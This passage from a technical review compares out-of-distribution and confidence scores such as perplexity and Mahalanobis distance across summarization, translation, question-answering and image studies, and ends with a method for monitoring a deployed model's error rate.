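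Using a separate network also has a drawback, because that network has no information about what the generating model learned. T3 measures how far a prompt is from 40,000 chosen requests. If those requests include questions about a rare disease that the generating model has learned nothing about, T3 will not flag a new question about the disease. It may also flag a Welsh question that the model could have answered correctly, if none of the chosen requests are in Welsh.

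## Both scores measured on the same language model

A detector that identifies unfamiliar text may not identify text that the model handles badly. To compare the two abilities, researchers have to compute a confidence score and an OOD score on the same model and judge the quality of its outputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this for a summarizer and a translation model in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. With the summarizer, perplexity was poor at detecting unfamiliar articles but helped predict which familiar articles the model would summarize well. Distance from the reference data was good at detecting unfamiliar articles but poor at predicting summary quality on familiar ones.

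### A summarizer trained on BBC articles

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on BBC articles with short summaries, a design the later AP-OOD tests copied. They then gave the model articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 news publications, Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues. The news articles are a mild shift from the training data. An index of word sequences shared with that data was 7.3 for new BBC articles, 6.2 for CNN and the Daily Mail, and 1.2 for the chat dialogues.

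PEGASUS has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's final hidden states over the article to get an input vector, and the decoder's final hidden states over the summary to get an output vector. One run of the model therefore gives the summary's perplexity, an input distance and an output distance, with almost no extra computation.

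The output distance depends on what the model writes as well as on how familiar the article is. Repetitive or irrelevant summaries look very different from the reference summaries, and Ren and colleagues suggest this is why output distances worked better than input distances for this model.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the reference data minus the distance from a broad background collection:

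RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

The mean μ and covariance Σ come from the reference data, and μ₀ and Σ₀ come from the background. A positive value means the text is closer to the background than to the reference data.

Suppose the reference vectors have a mean of (0, 0), the background vectors have a mean of (0, 3), and both have a variance of 1 in each direction. The ordinary squared distance from the reference mean is 9 for the point (3, 0) and 4 for the point (0, 2), so (3, 0) seems less familiar. Relative distance subtracts the squared distance from the background mean, which gives 9 − 18 = −9 for (3, 0) and 4 − 1 = 3 for (0, 2). By this score (0, 2) seems less familiar, because (3, 0) is unusual in a direction that does not separate the two collections.

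If both collections follow normal distributions, the relative distance is a likelihood ratio in another form. The negative log-density of a normal distribution is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so

RMD(z) = 2 ln(p₀(z) / p(z)) + constant

where p is the reference density and p₀ is the background density. The ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version has the same form, but it uses the probability of the text instead of the density of its vector.

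Ren and colleagues fitted the summarizer's distributions to 10,000 BBC examples and 10,000 pages from C4, a large collection of web text. For output distances, they took the reference vectors from human-written BBC summaries and the background vectors from summaries that the model wrote for the C4 pages. Using the model's summaries meant that people didn't have to summarize the web pages. The background vectors also reflect the model's typical faults on unfamiliar text, which sharpens the contrast with good summaries.

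### Recognizing unfamiliar articles

The table gives each score's AUROC for separating other sources from new BBC articles. The classifier is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the output vectors of BBC examples from those of C4 pages.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit | Forums | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
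| Input distance, ordinary | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output distance, ordinary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity detected Reddit stories fairly well. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was below 0.5, so the model was usually a little more confident about these than about BBC articles. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, which approximates an ensemble with less compute, raised this AUROC only to 0.497.

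Hofmann and colleagues repeated this experiment in their 2026 paper and confirmed that perplexity fails, with an AUROC of 0.417 on CNN and the Daily Mail. Their result for ordinary input distance, 0.690, was also close to the original. But their result for ordinary output distance was 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues took their reference vectors from human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using vectors that the decoder generates. Perplexity's weakness on this task is therefore better established than the very high scores for output distance.

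### Predicting which summaries are good

To measure quality, Ren and colleagues had three paid reviewers rate each of 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 summaries from each of four sources. They took the median rating and compared it with each score using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

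A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The signs in the table are set so that a positive value means that lower perplexity or a smaller distance goes with better summaries.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat dialogues | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
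| Output distance, relative | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

A tau of 0.256 means that perplexity put about 63% of pairs of BBC summaries in the right order, compared with about 53% for output distance and 50% for guessing. On chat dialogues, output distance did better, with about 66% of pairs in the right order compared with 53% for perplexity. With 100 summaries per source, a tau within about 0.13 of zero could easily be due to chance, so neither 0.053 nor 0.068 is good evidence of any relationship. The individual values are also imprecise, but both scores show a consistent trend across the four sources.

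The input distance had almost no relationship with quality within any source, yet it predicted quality better than perplexity when all four sources were ranked together. Average quality differed greatly between sources, with mean ratings of 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. A score that only identified the source of a text could therefore order many pairs correctly without distinguishing a good summary of a dialogue from a bad one. Most of the input distance's apparent ability to predict quality must come from these differences between sources.

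The output distance, the score that uses the model's summary, distinguished good summaries from bad ones within the unfamiliar sources. A detector that examined only the article would probably not have done as well.

### Combining the scores and withholding outputs

Since perplexity and distance have different strengths, Ren and colleagues combined them. The two scores have different scales, so they replaced each with its percentile rank, which is its position among N examples, and added the ranks:

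combined score = 100 × (rank of perplexity + rank of distance) / N

Suppose one summary is at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance, which gives it a combined score of 115. Another is at the 50th and 40th percentiles, which gives it a combined score of 90. The first summary looks better on perplexity alone, but it would be withheld before the second because its combined score is higher.

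Across all the rated summaries, tau rose from 0.300 for perplexity to 0.415 for the sum of perplexity and output distance. A linear regression fitted to an automatic measure of quality did about as well, at 0.422. A separate model that checks whether the article implies the summary scored 0.381, but it needs more computation. On Reddit and chat dialogues, however, output distance alone predicted quality better than the sum because perplexity contributed mostly noise.

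In selective generation, a system uses such a score to rank its outputs, withholds the worst-scoring share and shows the rest. Ren and colleagues plotted the average quality of the remaining summaries against the share withheld. The combined score gave the highest quality at almost every share, but its area under the curve was only slightly larger than that of perplexity (0.478 versus 0.458).

The combined score withheld Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and kept almost all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until about 30% of the total had been withheld. The model wrote "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of two of the CNN and Daily Mail articles with the worst combined scores, one about a man who fled from police and the other about a potato crisp shaped like a skull.

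The output classifier was the best detector but was poor for deciding when to abstain. Its AUROC was 0.989 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but its tau with quality across all the sources was 0.213, lower than perplexity's. It gave similar scores to the other news articles and the dialogues, although the model summarized the news much better. Relative distance ranked those news articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, so abstention based on it could remove the dialogues first.

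### Legal text and the translation results

Ren and colleagues trained an English-to-French translation model on a standard news-translation dataset. They measured quality with BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human one and usually gives a score between 0 and 1. The table shows part of the results. "Distance" is the relative distance of the input, and each tau compares a score with BLEURT within one source.

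| Source | Average quality | Detection AUROC: perplexity | Detection AUROC: distance | Tau with quality: perplexity | Tau with quality: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.674 | – | – | 0.309 | 0.147 |
| Law | 0.781 | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.197 |
| Medicine | 0.643 | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.224 | 0.013 |
| Computing | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.225 | −0.060 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.227 | 0.098 |
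| Koran | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.222 | −0.071 |

The experiment counted the legal text as unfamiliar because it came from a different dataset. But the distance score rated it as more familiar than new text from the training source, with an AUROC of 0.389 for inputs and 0.355 for outputs. About 49% of the distinct words in the legal text also occurred in the training data, compared with 45% for the familiar test text. The model also translated the legal text better than text from any other source, so withholding these translations would have been a mistake, even though the detector failed at its task of telling the datasets apart.

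Perplexity remained much more useful for translations than it did for summaries. It predicted quality better than distance did on every source in the table, including those that distance easily identified as unfamiliar, so the reversal seen with summaries is not a general rule. Adding the two scores raised tau across all sources from 0.286 to 0.361, but on the Koran it lowered tau from 0.222 to 0.161. Distance was better than perplexity for choosing which translations to withhold only when the system withheld more than about 65% of them.

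Hofmann and colleagues suggest that confidence scores suit translation because a sentence has few acceptable translations, whereas an article has many good summaries. This explanation fits the results on quality but not the two sets of detection results. In their translation test, perplexity detected text about computing and subtitles with an AUROC of 0.913 each, compared with 0.343 and 0.359 respectively in Ren and colleagues' earlier experiment. Both groups used the same training dataset and type of network, but Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Differences in training may therefore affect how well perplexity detects unfamiliar text, though neither experiment isolates this cause.

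### Distances against ensembles

The comparisons so far used one model's perplexity. Disagreement among several models should in theory be a better sign of missing knowledge. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) compared ensemble scores with Mahalanobis distance in translation, summarization and question answering. The models had 77 to 611 million parameters, and the translation and summarization ensembles each contained five models.

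The unfamiliar inputs were other kinds of text, text in other languages, or familiar inputs with their words shuffled. The table gives detection AUROCs for some of these tests. The single-model score is the average token probability of the best candidate output, which ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity. The distance is computed from the encoder's hidden states.

| Familiar task | Unfamiliar input | Single-model probability | Best of 14 ensemble scores | Mahalanobis distance |
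|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | French sentences | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| English to German | Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| English to Russian | French sentences | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| English to Russian | Reddit comments | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing film reviews | BBC articles | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Answering English questions | Russian questions | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

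The ensemble column favors ensembles because it shows their best score, chosen after the results were known. Other ensemble scores did far worse on the same inputs. One had an AUROC of 0.02 on the Russian questions, so the ensemble was almost always more certain about the Russian questions than about the English ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the network had seen so little Russian that it fell back on a default distribution based on token frequency.

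A model can also be highly confident when it copies its input, because once it begins to copy, the next token is easy to predict from the source. The English-to-German model reproduced the French sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti", raconte-t-il word for word instead of producing German. On a scale from 0 to 1, its uncertainty was 0.05 by token probability and 0.97 by Mahalanobis distance. The Spanish-to-English model that repeated a Catalan sentence failed in a similar way.

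With the English-to-Russian model, ordinary token probability detected French better than Mahalanobis distance did, at 0.88 compared with 0.74, and was also slightly better on Reddit comments. The difference for French is substantial, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe Mahalanobis distance's disadvantage in these cases as slight. The type of unfamiliar input does not by itself determine which score to use, because token probability detected the same French sentences poorly with the German model but well with the Russian model.

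Mahalanobis distance was much faster than the ensemble. In one translation test, generating and scoring the outputs took about 150 seconds with Mahalanobis distance and about 9,500 seconds with the ensemble, not counting training the ensemble's five models.

These AUROCs measure only how well the scores detect unfamiliar data. Average output quality fell on that data, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test whether the scores could pick out the bad outputs within each collection. In question answering, even a larger version of their model answered only 17% of one set of familiar English questions correctly. A perfect detector of Russian would have filtered out the Russian questions, which the model always got wrong, but let through all the English ones, including the 83% that it also got wrong.

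### Invented entities and a disagreement between judges

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, moved the comparison to a chatbot, Llama-2-7b-chat. They treated two reading-comprehension datasets as familiar. CoQA contains conversations about stories, and bAbIQA asks for facts such as which room a character is in. The unfamiliar questions came from ALCUNA, which asks about artificial entities made by combining attributes of real ones.

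The study tested 12 scores using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when a score ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is random. Even for Mahalanobis distance, the ratio measures how well the score predicts answer quality, not how well it recognizes invented entities.

They used automatic text comparisons, two language models and students to grade the answers. Their main results rely on grades from Google's Gemma, which they considered close to the human ratings. The table shows how much the choice of judge affects the results.

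| Score | CoQA: Gemma | CoQA: people | Invented entities: Gemma | Invented entities: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.419 | 0.168 | −0.131 | 0.711 |
| Perplexity | 0.381 | 0.159 | −0.103 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.139 | −0.012 | 0.414 | 0.334 |
| P(True) | 0.136 | −0.026 | −0.032 | 0.334 |

With Gemma as the judge, token entropy was best on CoQA and Mahalanobis distance was best on invented entities. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores based on token probabilities suit familiar questions, while density methods such as Mahalanobis distance, along with P(True), suit unfamiliar ones. But with human ratings, token entropy was best on invented entities, and Mahalanobis distance tied with P(True) for second-lowest of the 12 scores.

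The paper's main result therefore depends on Gemma's grades. If we trust the human ratings, the scores based on token probabilities predicted quality very well on the questions where they were supposed to fail. Even with Gemma's grades, the case for P(True) on invented entities is weak, since its ratio was below zero. The other density method, a variant of Mahalanobis distance designed to be less sensitive to outliers, also had a negative ratio, at −0.085. Token entropy doesn't lead on all the familiar questions either. On bAbIQA its ratio with Gemma's grades was only 0.092, while sequence probability had the best ratio, at 0.418.

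The human ratings are not a perfect standard either, as they cover only 600 of the ALCUNA answers. But in one of the paper's examples, an incorrect answer about an artificial entity received a high mark under the type of grading Gemma used.

The treatment of "I don't know" may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues told Llama it could reply this way to the ALCUNA questions, and they count this reply as the best possible answer. A short, standard reply is likely to have low token entropy, so a confidence score could do well by separating refusals from invented answers. The model judges were told to rate how closely an answer matches a reference answer, and their instructions do not mention refusals. If Gemma gave refusals low scores and the students gave them high scores, the same token entropies would produce opposite results. This is a conjecture because the reported ratios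 do not separate refusals from other answers.

The datasets differ in prompt content as well as familiarity. The CoQA and bAbIQA prompts contain the text needed to answer, whereas the ALCUNA prompts contain only a question and an example. A difference in scores between the datasets could therefore come from the missing text instead of the invented entities. Separating these causes would require questions about real entities in the same format as the questions about invented ones.

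### What happens within one kind of question

A larger comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 46 scores predict fabrication by Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The four tasks covered short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about non-existent things from HalluLens, and answers that should rely only on a supplied text. Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and relative Mahalanobis distance did equally badly.

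Agnimo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A density method measures how typical an answer's hidden states are, and a fabricated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so it can look just as typical. This explanation is consistent with Saeed and colleagues' finding that distance predicted their Qwen models' errors at about chance level.

Agnimo and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples from each dataset to fit the methods that need fitting, and evaluated the scores on other examples from the same dataset. The reference data for the questions about non-existent things would therefore be questions of the same kind, and a detector fitted to them would not be expected to flag a new one. The poor results are strong evidence against using distance to find errors within one kind of question, which is also where it failed on the BBC summaries. They provide little evidence about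 whether distance can detect a change from one kind of question to another.

Confidence scores were not reliable across tasks either. With the same model, the ranking of the 46 scores on one task was almost unrelated to their ranking on another, with an average tau between 0.09 and 0.13. Sequence probability had a high average AUROC, but its rank was unstable. When the larger Llama model was supposed to answer from a supplied text, the number of tokens in its answer predicted fabrication with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any uncertainty score. Longer answers gave the model more opportunities to add something unsupported.

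### The missing tests on larger models

Few studies appear to compare both kinds of score on larger models or on models that write out their reasoning. The language models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, and even the 2026 comparison by Agnimo and colleagues uses chat models released in 2023. Their choice was limited partly by the need for human labels, because the dataset they used for answers based on a supplied text has human annotations for only six models. They kept the three small ones with open weights so that they could compute every score.

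A newer model would need new annotations, and a closed model's hidden states would not be available. Hofmann and colleagues add that large models have such broad training data that it is hard to find text clearly outside it. Such text is easy to find for a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles, because anything from another publisher is outside its fine-tuning data. For a current general-purpose model, an experimenter would first have to show that the questions meant to be unfamiliar really were.

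## What out-of-distribution detectors get wrong

Training does not ensure that a model's hidden states will separate familiar inputs from every kind of unfamiliar one, even though they separated BBC articles from chat dialogues almost perfectly. Li and colleagues argue that distance and density scores fail for different reasons than confidence scores do, and that adjusting the formulas will not fix these failures.

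### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier that recognized aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. A classifier can tell cats from vehicles using features such as fur, which dogs also have. The vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three classes it was trained on with an AUROC of only 0.537.

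Li and colleagues estimated how much error of this kind is unavoidable by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector lacks this information because nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.95, they count the missing 0.05 as error that no score computed from those vectors can remove. Even their largest model had more than 5% of this error on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. They call this error "irreducible", which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate vectors that a linear one cannot.

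Detectors also do much worse than the oracle because they give weight to features that don't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose that familiar vectors have 1,024 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, and that unfamiliar vectors differ only by a shift of 4 in one dimension. A detector that uses only that dimension has an AUROC of 0.995. The squared Mahalanobis distance instead sums squared deviations over all 1,024. For familiar vectors it averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift raises that average by only 16, so the AUROC falls to about 0.60.

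Li and colleagues found a similar loss in real networks. They identified the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images together vary most, and kept as many as gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector significantly worse at detecting pictures of textures or of plants and animals. A developer therefore cannot choose the right features without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

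Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but on the transformer-based image models it barely improved detection or made it worse. In those tests, both of its terms came from familiar images. For the summarizer in the previous section, the background term came from web pages, which gave the detector some information about what unfamiliar text looks like. This may explain why the relative distance worked so much better there.

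Larger models and more varied pre-training improve detection, but some of the improvement comes from models having already seen the test images or others like them. Among 54 image models, Li and colleagues saw a sharp rise in detection of ImageNet-OOD for those whose pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Higher accuracy does not always improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image network, trained in different ways, using 21 detectors. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

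### The cost of training on outliers

If a network lacks the right features, an obvious remedy is to show it unfamiliar examples during training. In outlier exposure, the classifier learns to label familiar examples correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all K labels on a set of outliers:

L = E_in[−ln p(y | x)] − (α/K) E_out[Σ_k ln p(k | x)]

The first average is over familiar examples and the second is over outliers. The second average is lowest when every label gets a probability of 1/K, and α controls its weight.

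Li and colleagues applied this method to a classifier of ten kinds of object, with photographs from other categories as the outliers. It improved detection on most collections of new content but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also caused the loss of accuracy mentioned earlier, more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed style, noise or blur. This loss is understandable, because the method teaches the classifier to be unsure about a wide range of images, some of which resemble familiar objects in a new style.

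Outlier exposure causes the damage because it changes the network that gives the answers. AP-OOD avoids the damage because it doesn't change the language model's parameters.

### Density is not the probability of being unfamiliar

A generative model avoids the classifier's labels altogether and estimates p(x), the density of the familiar data. A low density seems to be exactly what "unfamiliar" means. But a system that must decide whether to flag an input needs the probability that the input is OOD, which also depends on how common such inputs are among unfamiliar data:

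p(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x))

Here p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar data, and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The density p_in(x) alone does not determine this probability.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar data from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. The points 2 and −2 are equally far from 0, so the familiar density is 0.054 at both, and a density detector gives them the same score. But the log of the ratio between the two densities is

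ln(p_out(x) / p_in(x)) = 2x − 2

At x = 2 the unfamiliar density is 7.4 times the familiar one, while at x = −2 it is about 1/400 of it. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, an input at x = 2 has an 88% probability of being OOD, and an input at x = −2 has a 0.25% probability.

A model that describes the familiar data worse can even be a better detector. In this example, the correct model, centred at 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred at −10 describes the familiar data very badly, but its density falls steadily as x increases, which is almost always the right order. Its AUROC is 0.921, the highest any detector can achieve here.

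Li and colleagues found the same thing with real images. They modeled ImageNet vectors with one normal distribution per category, as Mahalanobis distance with category labels does, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This worsened the fit to familiar images but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.9 has three times the density of 0.3. If we record x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere, and a detector that uses density scores the two points equally. The ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) does not change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

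Some methods use typicality instead of density, checking whether a sample falls where most of the probability lies. T3, which screens prompts for safety, relies partly on this idea when it treats a vector near the mean as unusual. Li and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on measuring each vector's length. If we average the vector's coordinates instead, nearly every sample gives a value close to 0, and a vector at the mean does too, so it counts as typical.

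Any such method also depends on how finely we divide the data. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, though both are familiar. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds, so someone has to decide in advance which differences matter.

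### What carries over to text

Most of this evidence comes from images. Li and colleagues' only experiment on text tests confidence scores, not distance or density. The argument about missing features is stronger for a classifier with three labels than for a language model. Representing topic, style, genre and much else helps a model predict the next word, whereas a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to represent the difference between a cat and a dog. This fits the near-perfect results for detecting new topics from the hidden states of LLaMA 7B.

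The gap between oracles and detectors does appear on text. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on newsgroup posts with one group left out, then tried to detect posts from that group. When the missing group was about Mac hardware, detectors without access to outside examples had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained with examples from the missing group reached 0.882, using measurements of how the model's vectors change when parts of the network are switched off. The model therefore contained much information that the detectors did not use. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it found the same kind of gap in 19 settings across seven datasets of images, documents and text.

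Density scores can miss a change of topic. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared two OOD scores, the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on familiar text and the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier. When the five most common categories of a news collection were treated as familiar and the other 36 as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.602 and the classifier's confidence 0.789. New categories of news use much of the same language as the old ones, so their density is not much lower. Repetitive inputs could also look familiar, because GPT-2 gave high probability to phrases that had already occurred in the input.

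An oracle trained on word counts from both groups in the same news collection scored 0.720, lower than the score from the classifier's confidence. An oracle's score is therefore an estimate that depends on its features, not an upper limit on detection in general.

The finding about covariance does not always hold. Treating all directions alike improved detection on images, but in the earlier comparison of safe and toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance did much better than ordinary distance, which does so too. Which directions matter depends on the difference the detector must find, as we would expect from the argument about irrelevant features.

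### The missing reference data

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which data were familiar, but a general-purpose language model's training data are vast, mixed and often secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) that even an open training set takes too much computation to process in full, and that a small sample is likely to be biased because the data are so varied. A detector can't reliably estimate the mean of such data, let alone their covariance.

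A detector fitted to text alone could also miss changes in a language model's goals or in the form of the interaction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, counts both as part of the model's target distribution. A chatbot may be in an unfamiliar situation because it has new tools or a different kind of task, even if every word of the request is familiar.

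A fine-tuning set is the most common substitute for the training data. This is reasonable for a system with a narrow purpose. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a news summarizer that receives a recipe. But the set doesn't cover what the model learned in pre-training, so the detector may flag inputs that the model handles well.

Task data can also be a poor substitute for the training distribution when calculating an OOD score. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues adapted a score that needs the mean of the model's hidden states over its training data, and used it to predict wrong answers by Llama 3.2 3B on common-sense questions. When they estimated the mean from that task's training questions, the score's AUROC was 0.628, slightly below the 0.632 of perplexity. Replacing the mean with the point at which the model's logits vary least across its vocabulary raised the AUROC to 0.661. That point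 is calculated from the output layer's weights alone, and for this model it is zero. The difference is small and comes from one model and one task, but it shows that adding real data does not necessarily improve the estimate.

A deployment log, the record of what people have asked a system, is broader. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder fitted to the model's hidden states on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Unusual inputs tend to need more features or to be rebuilt less accurately, and either raises the OOD score.

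Like the chosen requests in T3, a log records what people ask, but it doesn't show which prompts the model can answer correctly. It also goes out of date, partly because people change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Retraining the detector on the latest log would keep it current, but would also make any recurring type of failure look in-distribution.

Researchers can test detectors with invented entities, which must be unfamiliar to the model. These tests are useful but cover only one kind of novelty, since usually only the name is new. A detector's success on invented species may be weak evidence of how well it handles a real but obscure disease, or a familiar subject in a new kind of task.

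Training a small model from scratch gives a cleaner test. Suresh and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typos, and then added some. When every word contained a typo, the average number of active features in one layer rose by nearly 30%. We can be confident that the typos were unfamiliar to this model, but it has only 25 million parameters and was trained only on children's stories.

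For closed models, researchers can only infer which inputs are unfamiliar. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, measured how much the training data of open models overlapped with its own images. It estimated that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models, and based its argument about closed models on that estimate. The inference is plausible only if closed models were trained on similar data.

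A good detector can score poorly when a test wrongly treats familiar data as out-of-distribution. Balachandran describes a test on scanned documents in which one detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, far below chance. The model's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After memos were removed from both and the model was retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

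### Harmful and harmless shifts

Even a correct alarm may not be useful, because the model may handle an unfamiliar input well. Arora and colleagues measured detection and accuracy on pairs of similar datasets. In some pairs, the model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and in the others it judges whether one sentence implies another. The table shows six of their 12 pairs. Perplexity is measured on the input with fine-tuned GPT-2, and confidence and accuracy are RoBERTa's.

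| Familiar data | New data | Detection AUROC: perplexity | Detection AUROC: confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| SST-2 | IMDB (film reviews) | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 points |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 points |
| SNLI (image captions) | MultiNLI (many genres) | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 points |
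| SNLI | RTE (another source) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 points |

Perplexity detected the change from film reviews to business reviews almost perfectly, although the model's accuracy rose slightly. It was a little worse at detecting the change from SNLI to RTE, which lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. A system that withheld every input perplexity flagged would have discarded nearly all the business reviews for no benefit.

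Confidence detected the new source less well than perplexity in all six cases, but its AUROC tracked the loss of accuracy more closely. Across all 12 pairs, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy lost is 0.75 for confidence and 0.29 for perplexity. These correlations are rough because the pairs come from only six datasets. The pattern still makes sense, because confidence should be high on unfamiliar inputs that the model answers correctly.

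A change of style can also make a model less accurate. A typo usually leaves the right answer unchanged, which makes it a covariate shift. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. These models must have been trained on text with many typos, so an input can lower accuracy without being strictly new.

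The size of an OOD score doesn't show whether a shift is harmful. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on a standard set of small photographs. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. Photographs altered to deceive a classifier and photographs that were merely flipped both scored closer to familiar images than butterflies did. The name of the dataset was also a poor guide to harm in the experiment described earlier, where legal text looked familiar and was translated well.

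Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether they want to detect a shift or have the model answer correctly despite it. The second aim is often better when the shift is a different writing style or a photograph from another hospital. Achieving it makes the model's predictions less sensitive to the shift, and so less useful for detecting it.

### Monitoring errors instead of inputs

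To detect harmful shifts, a system can track its error rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. A change in the inputs that leaves accuracy intact should not trigger the alarm.

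Measuring errors requires correct answers, which are expensive to collect. The method therefore combines a few inputs whose answers people have checked with many whose answers come from a second model:

estimated error = η × (error on unchecked inputs, judged by the second model) + (true error on checked inputs) − η × (error on checked inputs, judged by the second model)

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1 and the second model estimates a 20% error rate on the unchecked inputs. On the checked inputs, it estimates 22%, but the true rate is 30%. The method adds this 8-point shortfall to the 20%, so the final estimate is 20% + (30% − 22%) = 28%.

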